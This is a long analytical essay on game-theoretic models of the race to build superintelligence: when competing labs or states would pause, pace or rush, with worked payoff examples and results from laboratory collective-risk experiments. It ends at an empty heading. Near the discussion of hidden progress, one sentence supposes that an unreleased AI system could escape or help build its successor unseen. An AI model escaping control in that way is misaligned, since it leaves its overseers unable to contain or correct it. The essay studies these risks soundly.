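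A team chooses only for itself, but it may still have reason to hold back if the other teams reason as it does. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made this kind of argument about the prisoner's dilemma in *Scientific American* in 1983. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hofstadter reasoned that if the players are equally rational and know it, they will all make the same choice. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, so a rational player should cooperate. He called this "superrationality".

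Hofstadter tested his theory on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have earned $57. So most of them didn't reason the way his theory requires, even though he had chosen them.

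The later teams don't have to be perfect copies of the first for this idea to work. Suppose there is some chance that all five think enough like the first team to do whatever it does, and that otherwise each has an independent 80% chance of waiting. Dropping out is then better than running now if the chance that they think alike is above about 36%, and better than burning the lead if it is above about 58%.

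Many philosophers would reject this calculation. If the later teams aren't reacting to the first team, its choice can't cause theirs, however similar their thinking is. On this view, a team that waits to make others more likely to wait is mistaking a sign of their behaviour for a cause of it. The objection is much weaker if later teams can see what the first one did, because its choice might then help cause theirs. But a second team that sees the first has stopped also knows that it could now win itself, which the first team's rivals didn't know when the first team decided.

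Real teams also differ in ways that matter more than their intelligence. Two companies may reason equally well and still choose differently if one's staff fear extinction and the other's consider it science fiction. A government that expects to lose a war without superintelligence has different incentives from a company that expects to lose customers. Laboratories whose researchers have trained together and read the same papers are the most likely to be similar, and rival states are the least likely. The chance that everyone waits depends on the team least like the first, which the first team may know very little about.

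Carlsmith's version doesn't rely on similarity, since a team can follow a policy that it merely hopes others will follow. The team then has to accept the 40% if they don't. It also has to decide which policy to hope for, and the wording matters a great deal. All six teams in the example would take "Wait unless you are safer than your rivals" as permission to go ahead. "Wait as long as every other team visibly waits" is harder to interpret in one's own favor, because the other teams can see for themselves whether the condition holds.

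## Models in which each team chooses once

Whether teams would keep to a rule like that depends on what each could gain by breaking it. Game theorists study this by listing each team's options and how much each team values every possible result. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest models, each team chooses once, without seeing what the others do. Real teams can watch each other and change their minds, which sometimes leads to different results, but the simple models are enough to explain why one team's restraint might lead its rivals to hold back too, or to go faster.

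### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither does. Suppose again that a world order led by your side is worth 1 to you and extinction 0, and that one led by the rival is worth 0.5 and a shared one 0.75.

If only you rush, the outcome is then worth 0.5 to you, as before. If both teams hold back, it is worth 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If only your rival rushes, you have a 40% chance of an order worth 0.5, or 0.2 on average. If both rush and each wins half the time, you get the average of 0.5 and 0.2, which is 0.35.

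| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.35 |

You do best to match the rival's choice. The rival has the same payoff table, provided it also thinks it is the safer team.

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect otherwise. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both rush, and both countries prefer the first.

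But you don't know what the rival will do. If the chance that it holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 0.675*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) to you and rushing is worth 0.5*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above 0.15/0.325, or about 46%, and rushing is better if it is below. The rival faces the same calculation, so its choice depends on what it expects from you. Carlsmith warns that these expectations can be self-fulfilling. If both countries assume that the other will rush, both will, whereas credible signs that one is willing to hold back make the other more likely to do the same.

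Now suppose rushing is much less dangerous. The risk is 10% if you build the system first and 20% if your rival does, and there is no risk if you both hold back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| You rush | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is now better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer 0.75 each to 0.65 each. A team that trusts the first team's promise to wait has a reason to wait as well in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has a reason to go ahead, because it expects to win easily.

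*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out where one game turns into the other. Let *W* be what a team gains by winning safely and *D* what it loses in a catastrophe, both compared with nobody building the system. If the rival has stopped and the risk is *r*, building the system alone is worth

(1 − *r*)*W* − *rD*

This is negative when *r* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a stag hunt at any risk above 10%. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

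This formula doesn't include how bad losing the race would be, because a team can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But that does affect how sure a team needs to be that its rival will hold back. In the first table, if the rival's order were worth nothing to you and the shared one were still worth 0.75, you would need to be about 59% sure instead of 46%.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts this with a nuclear arms race. Suppose nuclear weapons cost 1 to build, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. If the rival doesn't build them, a country gains 1 by building and nothing by not building. If the rival does, the country loses 1 by building and 2 by not building. This is a prisoner's dilemma because nuclear weapons don't kill their owners just by existing, whereas a superintelligent system might.

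One reader replied that the decision-makers may value winning more than this comparison suggests, because building the system quickly could determine whether they die of old age or live almost indefinitely. Anyone who thinks this way has a high *W* and will accept more risk before preferring to stop.

There may also be only one equilibrium, in which everyone holds back. Carlsmith mentions this possibility for cases where a second rushing country adds to the danger. Suppose that in his example both systems end up running and the risks are independent. If both countries rush, humanity then has a 20% chance of surviving (0.5 × 0.4). If survival is worth 0.75 on average, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 from holding back. Neither country would need to trust the other in order to hold back. This result depends on the two alignment efforts failing for different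 reasons and on the first system not shutting down the second.

### How much safety a lead allows

A team that decides to compete must still decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so a team with complete safety needs one more unit of capability to tie with a team that takes no precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

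A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing. If its lead over the second team is Δ, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the second team won't try to overtake as long as

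(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and there is a 50% chance of disaster. The second team would get 0.2 by losing (0.4 × 0.5) and no more than 0.2 by overtaking. The leader would like to be safer, but if it raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team would get 0.24 by losing and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level could only equal its lead of 0.3, and there would be a 70% chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.3, the same lead would allow complete safety.

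Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
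| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every case. More teams usually raise it too, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But more teams lower the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

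Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't even know their own capability, because a team can't respond to a close race if it doesn't know that the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Keeping measurements of developers' leads secret wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk, however. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer when they know everything than when each knows only its own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

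Teams could also reduce their enmity by sharing the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added to the model a pledge that whoever wins will give away part of the profits. If the winner gives away half, and every team values a donated dollar 80% as much as a dollar it keeps, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In their design, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. That seems a serious weakness if the prize is superintelligence.

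In this model, a team can always make its system completely safe by giving up one unit of capability. But the first team in this report's question doesn't know how to align its system, so giving up some speed may not make the system safe. No team in the model can decline to build a system, either. The model is most useful for a team that plans to use its lead for safety, since it shows that the team may be able to give up more than its lead if its rivals don't mind losing to it very much.

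In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams copy others that are doing well rather than calculating their own best choice. When the prize is close and unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, safe behaviour spreads only if cutting corners carries more than about a 78% chance of a disaster. Below 33%, all the teams are better off being unsafe. Between those figures, all would be better off being safe, but unsafe teams do better individually and the others copy them. With more teams, this middle range grows until there is no level of risk at which safe behaviour reliably spreads. In the basic version, only the careless team loses its winnings in a disaster, but Han and colleagues found the same ranges for a short race when the teams share the damage.

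### Teams that all mean well

Even teams that don't care about winning can end up running a dangerous system, because one of them may misjudge it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person who wrongly thinks it is beneficial. With *N* people who each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

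1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that five cautious teams can each run a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them runs it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten teams it is 65%. Because any one team can run the system, the most optimistic team effectively makes the decision.

Rabbits spread through Australia after one such decision. Many people could have introduced them, but hardly any wild rabbits lived there until 1859. That year a landowner named Thomas Austin, who reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, imported a dozen or two.

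Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, hold a vote, or allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic of the group. If the five teams voted and all obeyed the majority, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

A team can also learn from the others' refusals without any vote. If half of all such systems are safe and each team judges correctly 90% of the time, a team that judges its system safe should be 90% confident. If it then learns that an equally competent team examined the same kind of system and refused to run it, its confidence should fall to 50%. After four such refusals, it should be more than 99% sure that the system is dangerous. So a first team that waits gives later teams evidence of danger as well as an opportunity, as long as they believe it is waiting because of the danger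 and not because it is short of chips.

These figures assume that the teams make mistakes independently. Five laboratories that use the same flawed safety test might all be wrong at once. In that case the chance that somebody runs the system is only 10%, but a vote wouldn't lower that chance, and the fifth team would learn no more from four refusals than from one.

Giving every team a veto wouldn't solve the problem either. If a safe system needed the approval of all five, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted against them, but reply that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. A stronger reply in this case is that most mavericks' mistakes were easier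 to reverse than the escape of a superintelligent system.

### A moratorium between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when two states would each stop racing purely out of self-interest. Their model, from May 2026, has four variables:

- the gap in capability between the two states
- the advantage of winning, from 0 (losing is just as good) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
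- the cost of losing control of the system, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence

Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses becomes slower but may still win, and if it does, it has no risk of losing control.

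In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states with fairly little uncertainty (0.1 in the model's units), each has a 50% chance of winning if both pause. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. The formulas imply that racing alone is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 1.6, meaning that the gap in value between losing and a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing.

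The next table compares these states with a pair in which one state has a large lead and would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

| What the states do | Evenly matched | One far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
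| Both pause, without needing trust | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

In the range that depends on trust, the states are in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call the case where only the leader pauses "subversion". The leader does best to pause even though it knows the laggard won't, because pausing avoids the danger of its own haste and still leaves it a 62% chance of winning.

Both states find it easier to pause if winning matters less or if they are less certain that they can win. In the evenly matched case, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the *C* needed for a stable pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect.

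The results depend on the assumption that a pause removes all the risk. If states paused for a year or two and alignment remained unsolved, they would get less from pausing than the model implies, and *C* would have to be higher. Roussel and colleagues list other simplifications. The model has only two states, each makes one all-or-nothing choice, both agree on the cost of losing control, and the danger ends once somebody builds the system. They expect that more states would make a stable pause less likely.

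They also argue that governments increasingly take loss of control seriously, citing opinion polls, open letters by researchers, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so its signature doesn't show that it considers a catastrophe 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, let alone 8.9 times. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025.

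### Teams that deny the risk

A bigger problem for all these models is a team that doesn't believe in the danger and will rush whatever the others do. The game then can't be a stag hunt, in which every team would wait if the others did. The team isn't in a prisoner's dilemma either, because it has nothing to gain from an agreement in which everyone waits.

With the values from the first example and no risk of extinction, its choices look like this:

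| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| It rushes | 1 | 0.75 |

A race and an agreement are each worth 0.75 to the team, so it is indifferent between them. It would prefer the race if it thought it had a better than even chance of winning. Neither a promise from the first team nor a reliable way to check that promise can change the team's mind, but evidence that the system is dangerous might.

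Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that this describes many of the teams now building AI. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks, or don't care, for the race to be a coordination problem. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects the other teams would react with "This is awesome!", because they would be more likely to win and could hire more easily. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the field. He also rejects reasoning like Hofstadter's here, since he sees very little correlation between his decision to leave the race and other people's.

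Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and his argument supports the company's decision to keep competing. That doesn't make him wrong, but there is evidence against his argument. Grace (2026) points out in *An easy coordination problem?* that four of the people in the race themselves say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. At 10%, anyone who thinks a catastrophe is more than nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer to stop if the others do.

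A team that believes in the risk may still rush, however. Karnofsky suspects that some people would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in exchange for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. Like a team that thinks the risk is zero, they would rush because they think winning is worth it.

One team that will rush whatever its rival does is enough to change what a cautious rival should do. In the first example, the cautious team should rush if it thinks the other is less than 46% likely to hold back, even though it would much rather that both waited.

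## Models in which teams watch and respond to each other

A real team can slow down, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up again if the rival doesn't, which a team in those models can't do. A cautious team therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on one guess about its rival.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about their own profits would hold AI to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper in September, shortly after Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development.

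### Speed, safety and profit

In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its progress so far, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.5, a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year while the threshold rises by half a unit.

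There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or yearly rate of disasters, rises or stays level as the leader moves further above the threshold, and the follower's capability doesn't affect it. A leader that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until the threshold rises to its level.

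Before a disaster, each firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits by α a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers them by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

### The leader stops and the follower catches up

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always goes at full speed. A pacing firm's speed depends on where it is:

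| Position | What a pacing firm does |
|---|---|
| Behind its rival | Races until it draws level |
| Ahead of its rival | Races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses |
| Level, below the threshold | Races up to the threshold |
| Level, at the threshold | Advances exactly as fast as the threshold |
| Level, somewhat above the threshold | Pauses until the threshold catches up |
| Level, too far above the threshold | Races for good |

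The leader chooses the most profitable distance, which may be zero, and then pauses until either the threshold or the follower catches up. If the threshold catches up first, the leader advances with it until the follower catches up too. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses.

In this model, when the first team stops, the second team continues until it catches up and then stops too. It has no reason to stop earlier, because catching up raises its profits without adding danger. Fudenberg and Koh add that the leader would be less willing to wait for a slower follower.

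If real teams behaved like this, an observer who saw a rival keep racing after the first team paused might wrongly conclude that the pause had failed. The rival's intentions would become clear only once it had caught up, and by then the first team would have given up its whole lead.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

Suppose the firms discount future profits at 10% a year (*r* = 0.10), with α − β = 0.05 and *g* = 0.5. They start level at the threshold, and the hazard λ is the same at any distance above it.

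If both firms pace, their profits grow at half of 5%, or 2.5% a year, with no risk. Pacing is then worth

1/(0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3

times a firm's current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 5% a year until a disaster ends them, which is worth

1/(0.10 − 0.05 + λ)

The two values are equal at a hazard of 2.5% a year. At that rate, a race has a 63% chance of ending in disaster within 40 years and is certain to do so eventually. The firms are still indifferent because they discount distant profits heavily and count only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the damage to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

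### When pacing is an equilibrium

This comparison shows which future the firms would choose together. Neither can choose it alone, because if one firm slows down, its rival may not.

Whether one firm should slow down depends on α and β separately. Suppose α is 0.15 and β is 0.10. If a leader keeps to the threshold while a distant follower keeps racing, the leader's own progress raises its profits by 7.5% a year and the follower's progress lowers them by 10%. Holding back alone is then worth 1/(0.10 + 0.10 − 0.075), or 8 times the leader's current annual profit.

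| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces alone | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 13.3 | 8 | Only racing |
| 5% | 10 | 13.3 | 8 | Either |
| 10% | 6.7 | 13.3 | 8 | Only pacing |

At 1%, either firm would abandon an agreement to pace, because it can always get at least 16.7 by racing. At 5%, both firms would rather pace together, but a leader that expects its rival to race forever does better by racing too. At 10%, the leader would slow down even if it expected its rival to race forever.

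Pacing can be an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 2.5% here and matches the joint break-even. Racing can be an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)α, which is 7.5%. Only α appears in the upper limit because a firm that slows down alone gives up growth from its own progress and is still hurt by its rival's. If α were 0.30 and β were 0.25, the joint break-even would still be 2.5%, but the upper limit would be 15%. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range of hazards in which both may race even though neither wants to.

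(If the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh first work out which constant hazard would make racing from the threshold equally valuable, and apply the same limits to that.)

A leader may race to avoid only a small loss. In one example from the middle range, the leader is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Pacing until the rival draws level and then resuming racing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately.

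A long lead makes stopping less attractive in the middle range. In the worked example with a 5% hazard, a leader at the threshold stops only if its lead is less than about 3.9 years of full-speed work. With a longer lead, it would lose profits to the follower for too many years before they could pace together. At a 10% hazard, it stops however long its lead is.

The firms can also wait too long to pause. At a 5% hazard, two equally capable firms above the threshold pause only if the threshold will rise to their level within 4.6 years. Otherwise they race until disaster. At a 10% hazard, they would pause for up to 8 years. This seems a good reason for the first team to hold back before it builds a dangerous system, while its actual capability is still near the threshold, even if it knows how to build something far above that.

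So far each firm has considered only the current position. If firms also consider past conduct, they can pace as long as neither has broken the agreement, and race forever once either does. Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of permanent racing sustains pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to joint racing, provided the hazard never exceeds the upper limit. The threat is credible because racing is then itself an equilibrium. But the model leaves out misunderstandings, and a firm that mistook a rival's honest progress for cheating would start the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

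### If stopping is permanent

A pause may be hard to reverse if the staff leave and somebody else takes over the data centres. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, latest version August) assumes that if either of two firms stops, it can never restart. It also assumes that only further progress is dangerous, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. If only one stops, the other can still ruin both.

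When each firm sees immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival stood still. At that point, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and find it best to stop too. With the same profit formula, the firms reach this point when the hazard equals α.

The firms may stop quite late. If α is 15% and the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every year, both firms stop after 3.9 years. By then there is an 18% chance that the disaster has already happened.

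Now suppose that news of a stop takes six months to arrive on average, and that each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Say the hazard has reached a constant 20% a year and the other values are as before. Racing forever is worth 4 times current annual profit. Stopping first is worth 8.75 if the rival stops when it hears the news, but only 2.5 if it never does. A firm should therefore be willing to stop first if it thinks the rival has at least a 24% chance of following, because

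0.24 × 8.75 + 0.76 × 2.5 = 4

If each firm thinks there is less than a 24% chance that the other would follow it in stopping, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both would in fact have stopped. Above 24%, some risk of an endless race remains, because each firm would still prefer the other to stop first. At 50%, two firms that are both willing to stop race forever at most 10% of the time.

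### Hidden progress

A firm can race in secret if nobody outside sees its models until it deploys them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to cover this by adding a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build a lead before its rival notices. The rival may respond by racing, but it can't catch up.

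If the hazard is too low to make pacing worthwhile, no amount of openness helps. If it is above the upper limit, firms can pace however long the lag is. In between, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. For the worked example, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which firms can still pace |
|---|---|
| 2.6% | 3 months |
| 3% | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 8.1 years |

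A lag of a few months therefore matters mainly when the firms were barely willing to pace. But the limits shrink in proportion if all the annual rates rise together. If the rates in the example were ten times as high, including the hazard and the discount rate, the 8.1 years would become about ten months.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. They may understate the case for openness, because they assume that a hidden AI system does no harm and earns nothing until it is deployed. A real unreleased system could escape, or help to build its successor, before outsiders knew it existed.

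In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams ran the least risk when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. The difference seems to arise because those teams choose once, so they can use information only to see how close the race is and decide how many safety precautions to skip. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks its word, which makes cheating less profitable. A team could publish evidence that it is keeping to a limit without revealing everything about how far ahead it is, although the same measurement will often reveal both its compliance and its lead.

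Ignorance about rivals isn't always safe, even when teams choose only once. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a team that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Accurate information would reassure that team, but it could alarm a team that wrongly thought it was far ahead.

When firms don't trust each other, faster news can also do harm, so partial improvements in monitoring could make things worse before further improvements make them better. In an example from *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard is 1 a year, so a race lasts one year on average before disaster, and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, both firms can stop immediately, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between about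 seven months and 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait to hear that the other has stopped, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it arrives within about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow.

### A race that somebody can win

No firm wins the race in Fudenberg and Koh's models, so in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* a firm can retaliate by racing again if its rival breaks their agreement to pace themselves. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, the threat of retaliation would not deter the rival, because the rival would already have won.

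In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states to be the first to successfully use a dangerous new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge, and in each period it has some chance of moving up a level. At the top level, it can use the technology without risk. Below that, it can wait or use the most powerful version it can build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is between 0 and 1.

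If both states are at the second level and wait until one of them reaches the top, each has an even chance of losing, so the expected loss from waiting is *e*/2. Suppose one state instead uses the weaker version, which has a 50% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of disaster. This removes half of that expected loss, or *e*/4, but adds 0.01 from the risk of disaster. Even with a 1% risk, then, each state waits only if *e* is below 0.04, meaning that losing is less than 4% as bad as a disaster.

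In these models, whether the laggard takes risks before or after catching up depends on how hostile the two sides are and how likely its technology is to work. If hostility is moderate, or the technology probably wouldn't work, the laggard waits while it is behind and takes risks only once it has caught up. If hostility is high and the technology has a decent chance of working, it takes risks while it is behind and becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same power more safely. So a leader that waits and lets its rival catch up may make a very hostile rival more careful, but may lead a less hostile one to take more risks.

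Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the danger. In one example, with *e* = 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if that carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If the risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage. With the example's other values, research that lowered this risk from 21% to 16% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. A first team that drops out and gives away its safety research might therefore make later teams bolder. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share such work until it makes the technology substantially safer. When hostility is higher, rivals may already be willing to use the dangerous version, in which case sharing helps.

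*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model of a self-enforcing pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is within a certain range.

### How well the assumptions fit

Fudenberg and Koh include only two firms in both of their models, and they note that the argument for stopping in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms if everyone sees every stop immediately, because each firm that stops knows the remaining ones will see it, and so on until only one firm is left, which prefers to stop. But every firm has to be the type that would stop. If a first team had five independent rivals and still needed only a 24% chance that all of them would follow, each would have to be about 75% likely to do so.

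More firms may also mean less safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely once one of them succeeds. If the market is large enough, they race even though success has a negative expected value for them.

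The assumption that the safety threshold is known is harder to accept. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly how much capability is safe and run no risk below that level. Real developers disagree about whether today's systems are already above it. Two teams could sincerely promise to pace, set themselves different limits and each conclude that the other was cheating. They might do better to agree to limit something they can measure, such as computing power, even though it tracks danger less closely.

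Safety also improves at a fixed speed in the model, whatever the firms do. If a pausing firm moved its researchers to alignment, *g* would rise. At a *g* of 0.8, the limits in the worked example would fall from 2.5% and 7.5% to 1% and 3%, so at a 5% hazard only pacing would remain an equilibrium. But if alignment research depends on studying more capable systems, as Bostrom argues, a pause could lower *g*. At a *g* of 0.2, the limits would be 4% and 12%, and at a 3% hazard the firms would go back to racing. A first team can therefore make others more likely to hold back by using its pause to make progress on alignment, but it can't be sure how much progress it will make.

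Finally, the model assumes that both firms agree on the hazard. Suppose instead that the first team puts it at 5% a year and its rival puts it at 1%. The rival would rather race than pace even if the first team kept its word. Knowing this, the first team would race too, although it thinks joint pacing is worth a third more than racing. It would slow down alone only if it was ahead and thought the hazard was above 7.5%. If the two were level, slowing down would make the rival the leader and leave the danger unchanged.

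## Experiments and simulations on whether people follow restraint

The firms in those models hold back only when it benefits them. People are less consistent. They sometimes give up money to help strangers, and sometimes miss bargains that would have made everyone richer. Researchers have studied both behaviors in laboratory games with real money, including some in which one player holds back first while the others watch.

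### Averting a shared loss

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, after seeing what the others had paid in the previous round. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

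If all six players paid their fair share of €20, each kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each kept an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. So only the players facing a 90% risk had a clear financial reason to reach the target. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the 90% version, reports that only about half of those groups reached it. Players contributed more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups fell just short of the target, so they paid almost the full amount and still faced the risk.

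*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a later experiment in which groups did better when players could share their feelings and expectations, even if they came from different cultures. Communication made cooperative players more willing to keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but it had no effect on genuine free riders. A first team that explains why it has stopped might therefore encourage a worried rival to hold back too, but have no effect on one that doesn't care.

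Milinski's players knew exactly how much was enough, but AI developers don't. In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how much this matters, using groups of ten. In some groups, everyone lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips, and most of these groups reached that threshold. In others, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, and cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm.

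The incentives explain the difference. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, contributing that chip saves its owner €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the risk by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the person who gives it up, but the chips that groups needed to get that far cost €1 each.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know the safe level, so the experiment casts doubt on whether real firms would pace themselves as it predicts. An agreed limit on computing power might not help as much as the known threshold did, because a team that slightly exceeded the limit might suffer no harm.

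### When one player can spoil it for everyone

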